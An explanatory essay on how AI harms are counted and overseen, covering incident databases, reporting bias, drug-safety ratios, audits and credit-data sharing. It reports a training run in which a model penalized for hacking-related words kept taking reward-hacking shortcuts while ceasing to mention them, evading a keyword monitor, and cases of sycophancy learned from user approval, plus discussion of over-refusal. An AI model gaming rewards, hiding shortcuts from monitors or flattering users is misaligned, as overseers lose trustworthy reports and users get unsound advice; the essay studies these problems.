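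Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of the run, while features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the beginning to 36.4 percent by the end.

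If we treat the 26 percent as the increase in the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| **All shortcuts** | **100** | **126** |

On these assumptions, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while the number of mentioned ones fell by only about 10 percent. Hacking-related terms fell much more, which suggests that the model also used fewer of them when it did mention a shortcut. Someone who monitored the run by searching the reasoning for these terms would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown.

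Google also looked at a comparable run in which it hid the reasoning, so the penalty could not depend on it. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout training. This is fairly strong evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it caused the model to take more of them, since a model may do so over time simply because shortcuts earn good scores. The run was also small and did not contribute to any model that Google released, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs.

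Training made the penalized words less likely, while the shortcuts could still earn a reward. The effect on the record is the same as if the model had set out to hide the shortcuts, though it didn't need to intend to deceive anyone.

How easily a model learns this may depend on how much control it has over its written reasoning. Cheng points to a benchmark of this ability on which an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored higher than any model available in October 2026. The benchmark didn't exist when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, so nobody knew then how much of this control the model had.

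Dragan and Popa present the accident as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Developers who follow this policy have to accept that a model may plan a shortcut in its reasoning without being penalized for the plan. They can still penalize a shortcut they find in the finished work, but not one their checks miss.

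## How incident reports and complaints set oversight priorities

Regulators, insurers and other outside overseers see little of an AI system's ordinary use, so they tend to choose what to investigate from the reports that reach them. The equation for the first invented assistant's complaints applies to these reports too:

reported incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

Suppose reports about an assistant rise from 200 to 300 in a year while its use trebles, from 1 million conversations to 3 million. Reports per million conversations then fall from 200 to 100. If people report harms as readily as before, the harm rate has halved. If their habits have changed, the same figures fit quite different histories:

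| Reporting rate | Harm rate | Total harms |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Halves | Rise by half |
| Halves | Unchanged | Treble |
| Doubles | Falls by three-quarters | Fall by a quarter |

An overseer who watched only the number of reports would probably give this assistant more attention, while one who divided that number by use would give it less. Neither is clearly wrong, because in the first row each conversation has become safer but the assistant causes 50 percent more harm in total.

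### How an incident reaches a database

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes six filters that a harm must pass through before it enters a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize AI as the cause, record it and report it. The database's editors or software then have to find the report, and the incident has to fit the database's definition.

Two examples show how much the filters can differ. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 incident at a high school near Baltimore, where an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun and armed police handcuffed the student. In a hypothetical example from the paper on the six filters, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country gives worse scores to people in certain postcodes.

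The student knew about the harm immediately, and the detector had obviously caused it. An armed police response also leaves records and attracts English-language reporters, whose articles are easy to find for inclusion in the databases. A rejected borrower, by contrast, sees only the rejection and may blame a low income. The lender has no reason to publicize its mistake, individual borrowers may not have the money to sue, and the evidence may disappear when the lender replaces the model.

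An incident must pass all six filters, so small differences at each one compound. If a type of incident has an 80 percent chance of passing each filter, 26 percent of such incidents reach the database. At 50 percent per filter, only 1.6 percent do. These percentages are invented, but the paper predicts a similar effect in real databases, which would favor sudden, novel harms to articulate English speakers and tend to miss slow harms spread across many people.

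The databases also depend on who contributes. By 2026 the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named people had sent 4,932 of them. Most contributors submit articles they come across. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* found that, in May 2024, seven submitter names (one of them "Anonymous") accounted for 70 percent of the AI Incident Database's incidents. In AIAAIC, 47 percent of incidents were from the United States and 2.3 percent from India. These country shares reflect what contributors read as well as where AI causes harm.

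The number of incidents a database records depends partly on how it groups news articles. In 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's automated monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards that could plausibly have led to harm. The monitor processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so coverage of a later trial may create a second entry for the same event.

Companies seldom supply the information missing from incident reports. The AI Incident Database began recording public responses from developers and deployers in 2023, partly to learn what had gone wrong. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that only 5.8 percent of the incidents added since then had a response.

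For AI agents, the missing details matter more. Suppose an agent emails private data to a stranger. It may have followed a malicious instruction on a web page or misunderstood its user. To find out which, an investigator would need the agent's activity logs, its written reasoning and information about its tools. Public reports usually leave these out (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*), so an overseer may know that an agent caused harm without knowing what to fix.

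### What collections of incidents can show

Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. The main harm to the child was sexualization or sexual exploitation in 447 of them, about a third, and addiction or compulsive use in 79.

These counts don't establish that the first kind of harm is nearly six times as common. A fake nude photograph that circulates in a school is a distinct event that parents, police and reporters can identify, whereas dependence on a chatbot develops gradually and in private. The researchers' list of possible harms included desensitization, but none of the 1,331 incidents fell into that category. They warn that the collection doesn't measure how often each harm happens to children who use AI. Every account came from an adult or an institution, such as a journalist or a regulator, rather than from the child.

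A collection of incident reports is more useful for learning how harm can happen than for measuring how often it does. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The girls in the images had never used the app, so a safeguard that relied on recognizing them as users could not have protected them. One well-documented case is enough to reveal that weakness, however many similar cases go unreported.

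Causes are harder to count. Jiao and colleagues attributed 779 incidents mainly to how people and organizations deployed, designed or governed the system, and only 196 to technical failures of the model. They treat this result as provisional because the people who classified the causes agreed only moderately with each other. It is also easier for reporters to find out that a school had no age limit than that a model behaved unreliably, so some technical failures may have been counted in the first group.

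*Whose Risks Count?* compared its 1,901 incidents with company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These filings must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For half of the incidents, the company involved disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67 percent of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

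Two incidents involving Google in November 2024 illustrate the difference. Its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk the company's filings had warned about. Changes to its search engine also cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent, a risk the filings did not mention. According to the study, this is because harms to the public at large rarely give any individual a legal claim, so they may never cost the company enough to interest investors.

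That is plausible, but the researchers could see only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them. They also matched incidents to filings by broad type of risk, so a general warning about inaccurate AI could count as covering a specific failure. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents.

The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. Harms to society at large hardly contributed to that improvement, since companies still failed to disclose 96 percent of them after the start of 2024. An overseer who checked the incident databases against filings would confirm system failures much more often than these harms, and might wrongly conclude that the failures matter more.

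### Separating harm from use

To learn whether AI is becoming more harmful or only more widely used, an overseer needs an estimate of exposure. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* recommends beginning with a question specific enough to count: among which people or conversations, exposed to what, did how many harmful events occur, and over what period? Researchers then estimate harm and exposure in two periods. Comparing the two rates of growth places the problem in one of four categories:

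| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm rate rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm rate falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

The best evidence is a direct count from an authoritative source, such as crash filings for vehicles. If there is no such count, researchers combine partial sources or ask experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, the paper advises giving no answer.

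Its main example is about Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. A conversation counted as harmful if the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
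| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |

The number of database entries rose sixfold while the estimated harm rate nearly halved. The problem therefore belongs under "mitigating", even though there were 1.6 million more harmful conversations than the year before.

Most of the estimate depends on figures from OpenAI. The company said that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers inferred from its tests on difficult conversations of this kind that undesired responses had fallen from about 60 percent in early 2025 to 8 percent by the end of the year. They applied both figures to every chatbot used in the United States.

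They then multiplied the total number of such conversations by the share of undesired responses to calculate how many were harmful. The fall in the harm rate is therefore based entirely on OpenAI's tests. If other companies' chatbots improved less, the true fall was smaller. Companion apps such as Character.AI are a particular concern because they are popular with teenagers, and most of the widely reported deaths involved teenagers.

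The researchers also simulated errors in their estimates, allowing the harm figures to be off by about a factor of two and the exposure figures by 1.5. The simulations gave a 59 percent probability that "mitigating" is right and a 10 percent probability that the problem is escalating. The remaining cases gave no clear answer.

Underreporting doesn't distort the trend between two years if the same share of harms is reported in both, even if that share is only one in a thousand. But a widely covered lawsuit can make people report a larger share, and reports can then rise even if harms don't.

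In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) attempted a similar comparison for the most advanced AI systems as a whole. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, and the others include researchers and insurers. Their incident index combines database entries, lawsuits and companies' moderation figures, and their use index combines user numbers, messages, processed text and business spending. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index grew 3.8-fold and the use index grew 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent.

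The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two data sources, but the sources could share a bias. If the reporting rate had dropped to a fifth of its 2023 level, the ratio would have fallen just as far with no change in the harm rate. A database that relies on a small group of contributors is unlikely to grow 19-fold in two years, however many incidents occur, and Trout and colleagues suspect that it is heavily affected by growing underreporting.

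Some of their other sources have the opposite bias, because a company that bans more accounts may simply have become better at detecting abuse. The improvement was much smaller in their only comparison within a single company. OpenAI's moderation actions grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while its users' messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions per message fell by about an eighth.

Software security has the advantage of two separate records. Researchers register the flaws they find in programs, and security firms track which ones attackers exploit. In an invented example, the number of flaws registered in a year doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, and the share that attackers exploit stays at 1.4 percent.

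The number of exploited flaws doubled along with the number of registered flaws, from 700 to 1,400, so the exploited share stayed at 1.4 percent. If people had only been searching harder and finding unimportant flaws, that share would have fallen by half, to 0.7 percent. The second record also helps companies decide which flaws to repair first, which is difficult to do from a list of 100,000.

### How drug regulators manage without exposure data

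Drug regulators have long worked with reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers. These reports don't show how many people took the drug without trouble. The US Food and Drug Administration warns that its reports can't be used to calculate how often a side effect occurs. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that typically about 94 percent of side effects went unreported.

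Regulators get around this by comparing reports with other reports. In this invented example, a new drug has 500 reports:

| | Liver injury | Other side effects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver injury makes up 5 percent of the new drug's reports and 1 percent of other drugs' reports. The proportional reporting ratio is 5 percent divided by 1 percent, or 5. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of Proportional Reporting Ratios*, suggested investigating when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation.

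The method works without exposure data because it uses each side effect's share of a drug's reports. If *N* people take the drug, *h* is the rate of one side effect and *r* is its reporting rate, the drug should generate *N* × *h* × *r* reports of that side effect. The drug's total reports should equal *N* times the sum of *h* × *r* over all its side effects. Dividing the first number by the second gives the share, and *N* cancels. A general reluctance to report problems with the drug also cancels if it lowers the reporting rate of every side effect by the same proportion.

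Publicity usually affects one side effect more than the rest. If a news story about liver injury prompts 50 more reports of it for the new drug, the drug will have 75 cases among 550 reports, and its ratio will rise from 5 to 13.6 although the drug has not changed.

An older drug that is notorious for a side effect can instead hide the same problem in another drug. Suppose the notorious drug has 2,000 reports in the comparison group, including 800 of the group's 1,000 liver injuries. If liver injury makes up 1 percent of the group's reports and 1 percent of the other drug's reports, the other drug has an unremarkable ratio of 1. Without the notorious drug, liver injury makes up only 0.2 percent of the group's reports, and the ratio rises to almost 5.

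The ratio also can't show whether a drug is safe overall. A drug that doubled the rate of every side effect would leave the mix of reports unchanged, so every ratio would be 1. For these reasons, regulators treat a high ratio as a reason to examine the cases and look for better data, not as a measure of risk.

Overseers of AI could use the same calculation when companies don't publish usage figures. If dangerous medical advice accounts for 6 percent of complaints about one assistant and 2 percent of complaints about others, the ratio of 3 is a good reason to examine that assistant's medical answers. It doesn't show that the assistant is more dangerous, since its users may ask more medical questions.

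### The case for relying on complaints

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz defended complaint-driven oversight as a sensible choice, replying to critics who thought the US Congress neglected its duty to supervise government agencies. They compared it with "police patrol" oversight, in which Congress examines a sample of an agency's work in search of violations. In the complaint-driven kind, which they called "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups inspect agency decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and steps in when they complain.

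McCubbins and Schwartz argued that politicians have good reasons to prefer alarms. On patrol, politicians spend most of their time on decisions that bother nobody, and they can still miss serious violations because they look at only a sample. With alarms, complainants do much of the searching at their own expense. Legislators often can't say in advance what would violate a vague law, and complaints help clarify what it should mean in practice.

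These arguments apply fairly well to AI. Nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose assistant might do wrong, and users try far more situations than any inspector could. Complaints can also reveal an unexpected problem within hours.

Fire-alarm oversight works only if someone complains. McCubbins and Schwartz conceded that it gives more weight to individuals and organized groups than to the public at large, though they thought whether this was a fault depended on one's politics. Their argument also depends on affected people knowing they have been harmed. A rejected applicant who doesn't know that an algorithm made the decision has no reason to complain about the algorithm.

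Cities offer some of the best evidence on who doesn't complain, because officials can compare complaints with the condition of the streets. Kontokosta and Hong's *Bias in Smart City Governance* (2021) combined Kansas City's 311 complaints with road assessments, records of code violations and a survey of residents. Low-income and minority neighborhoods had greater need but were less likely to report bad roads and minor nuisances. When they did complain, they prioritized more serious problems. A city that used complaints to decide which roads to repair first would therefore have favored neighborhoods with less need.

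In *Quantifying Spatial Under-Reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2024) found a way to estimate reporting speed without inspections, using repeat reports of the same problem, such as a fallen tree. Suppose the second report arrives, on average, two days after the first in one district and eight days after it in another. If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, the average wait from the tree's fall to the first report should be the same as the average gap between reports in each district. They applied the method to more than 100,000 reports in New York and 900,000 in Chicago, and found substantial differences in reporting speed by area, income and other social factors.

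An AI company could try this method with complaints about a known fault, such as a broken feature, if it could tell which complaints concerned the same fault. The method wouldn't work well for news-based databases such as the AI Incident Database, which had 4,743 reports on 962 incidents when Richards and colleagues studied it. Journalists follow up one another's stories, so the second article about an incident is hardly independent of the first.

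### Systems and users with few reports

The closest AI counterpart to a thin-file borrower is a system, language or group of users with few reports of any kind. A system may have few reports because it is reliable, because it is little used, or because its users don't know where to complain. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* lists treating sparse data as an absence of harm among the main problems with raw incident counts.

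In an invented example, an assistant works worse in a language that few of its users speak:

| | English | Smaller language |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a month | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Harm rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Harms | 1,000 | 20 |
| Reporting rate | 5% | 5% |
| Expected reports | 50 | 1 |

Conversations in the smaller language are ten times as likely to cause harm, yet the team should expect an average of only one report a month about them, and none in about 37 percent of months.

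Working on the English version first may still be reasonable, since it causes 50 times as much harm in total. But the lack of reports doesn't show that the assistant is safe in the other language.

What a lack of reports shows about the harm rate depends on the number of conversations and the reporting rate. If *n* conversations produce no reports and the reporting rate is *r*, the harm rate is probably below 3/(*nr*), using the standard approximation for a 95 percent upper limit. With a reporting rate of 5 percent, that limit is 3 percent for 2,000 conversations and 0.006 percent for a million. If the complaint form is only in English and the reporting rate in a smaller language is 1 percent, the limit for 2,000 conversations in that language is 15 percent, which is too high to be reassuring.

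Insurers treat such cases in two opposite ways, just as lenders may accept or reject everyone with no credit history. Trout and colleagues report that most insured risk from AI agents sits in existing policies that don't mention it or charge for it. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters in the Lloyd's insurance market believed their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only one in five businesses described their governance of autonomous agents as mature. Some insurers, by contrast, have started to exclude AI from their policies.

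Insurers usually enter a new market by offering limited cover and extending it as claims data accumulate, much as Chilean retailers raised card limits for customers who repaid. Trout and colleagues think AI changes too quickly for this. By their figures, the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so last year's claims may come from a very different product. They recommend testing each agent on realistic versions of its job and using the scores to set prices.

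Unlike incident records, tests can provide evidence about a system before anyone has used it. But they cover only the situations their designers thought of, and a developer with an English-speaking team may overlook the same languages that produce few reports. An overseer could also check a random sample of ordinary use, and take more of it from groups that seldom complain.

### What companies must report by law

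Most AI incident reporting is voluntary. The main exceptions are in the European Union, California and New York, and American companies must also report certain crashes involving automated driving.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office |
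| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | State emergency services office |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers of the most advanced models | Similar events | State authorities |

High-risk systems under the EU law include some that help make decisions about jobs or credit. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* describes the purposes of Article 73 as detecting risks early, enabling quick action and building public trust. The training company AI CERTs lists the draft's deadlines as two days for widespread infringements or damage to critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious incidents. California allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and New York will allow 72 hours.

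The Commission originally expected the reporting duty in Article 73 to apply from August 2026. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that an amendment effective July 27, 2026 set fixed delays for high-risk obligations. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for most high-risk systems. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the main requirements for those systems, so the reporting duty may formally apply already, but in practice providers will probably start reporting when the other requirements begin.

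General-purpose models are further along. The AI Office's powers to enforce the rules for them began on August 2, 2026, according to Mills.

These laws will add little to the public record. The EU doesn't require anyone to combine the reports that different authorities receive or to publish them, and neither state law requires public disclosure. The two state laws also exclude most developers and nearly all everyday failures. Neither would cover a biased credit-scoring model from a small company, and the lender's customers might not know that the model had harmed them.

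The EU also requires providers of high-risk systems and of the riskiest general-purpose models to monitor their products after release, which could produce the exposure figures that incident reports lack. However, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that neither the Act nor its code of practice specifies how companies should analyze the data, so two providers could calculate harm rates that aren't comparable.

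## What records of success add and what they distort

Complaints and incident reports would be easier to interpret alongside records of what went well. An AI developer can learn about good outcomes from users' praise, random audits of ordinary conversations, or its own usage data. Praise is the easiest to collect, but training on it can teach a model to flatter people.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

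In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, even when it is false or unwise.

OpenAI had made several changes at once, including adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

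The ratings behind the new reward included complaints as well as praise. That doesn't solve the problem, because people who enjoy hearing that they are right have little reason to press thumbs down, even if the advice is bad.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good. The company also ran an A/B test comparing the new version with the old one, and the small group of users given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. Its A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, so the company was partly checking the update against the same kind of signal it had used in training.

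The release reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI withdrew the whole update, not just the new reward, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let testers' concerns block a launch even when the A/B results look good. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

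Meta ran a more controlled test of training on praise. Users of its chatbot can mark a message with a heart, and do so for about 0.1 percent of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict these hearts, treating every message without one as a negative example. They then trained three chatbots, changing only the weight given to predicted hearts in training, and tested them on real users.

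Placing a small weight on hearts raised their number by 9.7 percent, and a larger weight raised it by 28 percent. If the starting rate was 0.1 percent, the larger increase would be about three more hearts per 10,000 messages. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell. With too much weight on hearts, a model could learn to sign off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart when a conversation ends. The heart predictor also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, and filtering its training data barely helped.

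### Why approval rewards agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human approval makes a model more agreeable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's choices between answers, and the developer trains the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its original behavior. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to:

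old probability × *e*<sup>β × reward</sup>

Here β measures how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and before training the model agrees 30 percent of the time and corrects the user the other 70 percent. If agreeing earns one point more than correcting, training with β = 1 raises agreement to 54 percent, and training with β = 2 raises it to 76 percent. If correcting earns the extra point, agreement falls to 14 percent at β = 1.

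In practice, some agreeing answers score much higher than others, and strong training favors the highest-scoring ones. Suppose every correction scores 1 point, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and one in ten is so charming that it scores 5. Agreeing answers then average only 0.5 points, and light training (β = 0.1) reduces their share from 30 to 29 percent. Strong training (β = 1) favors the charming answers enough to raise that share to 71 percent, so a developer who tested only a lightly trained version would miss the problem.

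The extra reward for agreement comes from the people who compare the answers. In the standard statistical model, if they prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 60 percent of the time, the reward model learns to score the agreeing answer about 0.4 points higher. This bias favors whatever the user believes, so collecting comparisons from both sides of a political debate doesn't remove it.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistaken belief. Rating buttons in a chatbot work this way, but a developer can instead hire raters to judge answers to other people's prompts.

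The researchers tested how often reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or unjustified challenge to each, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per question. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. A reward model that favors correct answers on most questions can therefore still encourage sycophancy on many others.

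The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the first example, a penalty of one point would keep agreement at 30 percent. But agreement is hard to detect, since a model can endorse a view just by choosing which facts to mention. A model trained against an unreliable detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

### The argument for prohibitions

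This penalty is a prohibition added to a system that otherwise learns from approval. Quan Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, wants developers to rely on prohibitions much more heavily. The argument has five steps:

1. Which answer is better depends on who is asking and why, and on many qualities that affect one another, such as accuracy, tone and length. No finite set of rules or comparisons can fully describe this.
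2. A choice between two answers keeps very little of that information, so a model trained on such choices learns superficial signs of quality, such as agreement with the user.
3. Faults are simpler. Each is either present or absent, and a checker can look for it without knowing what else people want. A finite list could in principle cover them all.
4. Prohibitions don't conflict, and adding one never readmits an answer that an earlier one ruled out. The set of permitted answers can only shrink.
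5. After enough prohibitions, almost any answer that remains is acceptable, and the model is already capable of producing one.

Cheng concludes that developers should focus on learning what people reject. The paper cites the success of penalty-only training in mathematics and the philosopher Karl Popper's point that one counterexample can refute a general claim, while no number of confirmations can prove it. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may still need positive signals.

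The fifth step fails on the paper's own examples, which are bans on generating malware, fabricating citations, revealing private data and contradicting established facts. A refusal or an empty response violates none of these bans.

We could add over-caution to the list as "never refuse a harmless request." But to check for it, someone must decide whether the request was harmless and whether a useful answer existed. Both depend on who is asking and why, which is what made preferences hard to specify in the first step. Any preference can be reworded as a prohibition ("don't be less helpful than you could be"), but that doesn't make it easier to check. Mathematics largely avoids this difficulty because the checking program counts a refusal as wrong.

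Prohibitions can also conflict. Suppose a toddler has swallowed some tablets and a parent asks how many would be dangerous. If a model is forbidden both to state toxic doses and to withhold urgent safety information, it breaks a rule whether it answers or refuses. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, describes a similar dilemma in medicine in *Safety-III* (2026), where leaving a patient untreated can be as dangerous as a risky treatment.

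Each new prohibition can only shrink the set of permitted answers, and enough prohibitions may leave no good answers in it. Checkers also make mistakes. If each of 100 independent checks wrongly rejects 1 percent of good answers, only 37 percent of good answers will pass them all.

Popper's point about refutation concerns general claims. One lie refutes the claim that a model never lies, but no number of honest answers proves it. This doesn't help much with training, which mostly deals with individual answers. Confirming that Paris is the capital of France is no harder than refuting the claim that it is the capital of Germany.

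Cheng's argument is more convincing for faults that a checker can recognize with little context, such as a citation to a book that doesn't exist. Sycophancy may be one of these faults, at least when the user has stated a plain falsehood.

### How many cases an audit needs

A random audit can find good and bad outcomes that users never reported. The developer draws cases at random from those that produced no report, and reviewers judge how each one turned out. To estimate a failure rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95 percent confidence, the number of cases they need is about:

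*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

If 1 percent of the silent cases are failures and each review takes three minutes, the audit requires:

| Margin of error | Likely range of estimates | Cases | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 points | 0.5% to 1.5% | 1,522 | 76 |
| ±0.25 points | 0.75% to 1.25% | 6,086 | 304 |
| ±0.1 points | 0.9% to 1.1% | 38,032 | 1,902 |

Halving the margin of error requires reviewing four times as many conversations. The total number of conversations hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a service with a billion conversations needs about the same sample size as one with a million.

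A much smaller audit can still be useful. The earlier record of 150 complaints and 10 messages of praise was compatible with silent failure rates of 1.0, 3.6, 13.7 or 49.3 percent. In a random sample of 300 silent cases, we would expect about 3, 11, 41 or 148 failures, respectively. Fifteen hours spent reviewing that sample would usually be enough to tell the four rates apart.

Reviewers' mistakes can affect an audit's accuracy more than the size of the sample. Suppose reviewers catch 80 percent of bad answers but also wrongly reject 1 percent of good ones. If the true failure rate is 1 percent, the measured rate will be about 1.8 percent, and more than half of the answers they reject will be good. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias. To remove it, the developer would need to measure the reviewers' error rates and correct for them.

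Most human audits are too small to measure how often rare harms occur. Estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within half its value requires reviewing about 154,000 cases, which takes 7,700 hours at three minutes each. Developers therefore use AI models for much of the reviewing.

In an audit of this kind published by Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues used a privacy-preserving automated tool to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations from a single week. They looked for conversations that might lead people to believe false things, adopt value judgments that weren't their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

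With a sample this large, random sampling error would be only about 0.005 percentage points on a rate of 0.1 percent. Errors by the automated reviewer could matter far more. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, half the flags behind a measured rate of one in 1,000 would be false alarms. The study also mostly measures the potential for harm, because transcripts seldom show what the user did next.

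In a separate analysis of conversations that users had rated, the researchers found that those with moderate or severe potential for these harms received a thumbs up more often than average. Many of them would therefore have counted as successes in a record of praise. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it. If they had given the draft a thumbs up when they first saw it, the record would still show a good outcome.

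### Why card lenders stopped sharing good records

The company that runs an AI system has the most complete data on ordinary use, but it may not want to share them. American credit card lenders faced a similar choice. For years, most of them told credit bureaus how much each customer paid every month. Those amounts can distinguish customers who otherwise look the same:

| | Customer A | Customer B |
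|---|---|---|
| Balance on every statement | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Monthly payment | $40 | $2,000 |
| Debt carried over | $1,960 | $0 |
| New charges each month, including interest | $40 | $2,000 |

Customer A earns the lender interest, while Customer B earns it a fee from the shop on every purchase. In 2013 the credit bureau TransUnion launched a product called Trended Data, which used payment histories to identify both kinds of customer, and the other large bureaus soon followed. Lenders could buy this data to target their rivals' best customers without contributing their own data.

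Many lenders responded by withholding the payment amounts. Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad (2025), in *Unraveling Information Sharing in Consumer Credit Markets*, found that the share of card accounts with reported payment amounts fell from 89.1 percent in November 2013 to 35.8 percent in December 2022. Lenders kept reporting late payments, balances and credit limits. By the end of 2022, 165 million people had at least one card whose payment amounts were missing from their credit file, so they could not use the file to show that they paid that card in full.

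The lenders that stopped sharing payment amounts had more to lose. Their customers spent 31 percent more than those of lenders that continued, and generated 36 percent more in interest and fees, after subtracting losses from unpaid debts. Payment amounts hardly helped to predict profits on car loans, and car lenders shared them for 98.4 percent of loans in 2022.

A few very large lenders account for most of the decline, so the statistical estimates are imprecise, but the lenders' own explanations support the same conclusion. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau asked the six largest why they withheld the data. Its report *Why the largest credit card companies are suppressing actual payment data* concludes that they wanted to make it harder for competitors to offer their customers better deals. One lender began withholding the data, and the others soon followed. American Banker's *CFPB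 hammers big card issuers for 'suppressing' credit reporting data* adds that one company cited its "proprietary interests" and another the cost of reporting.

Lenders in Britain and Canada kept sharing payment amounts after similar products arrived there. British lenders must contribute data to receive it and can't use it for marketing. Canada doesn't require lenders to contribute, but it bars them from targeting individuals with card offers. Lenders may therefore be willing to share good records if rivals face limits on how they can use them.

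AI developers publish some information about use, but often not what an overseer would need to calculate a harm rate. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, but that figure doesn't show how many conversations are about medicine, for example, or how many are in Polish. They assumed 100 million conversations a day to estimate how many their findings might represent, even though two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. Han and colleagues report percentage increases in hearts but redact the live rates from one of their charts.

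Developers may withhold these counts because a breakdown by task would show rivals where demand is growing. There is much less evidence of this motive for developers than for card lenders, though, and developers' incentive should be weaker because totals don't identify individual customers. A regulator could weaken it further by collecting the counts from every developer and publishing only the harm rates.

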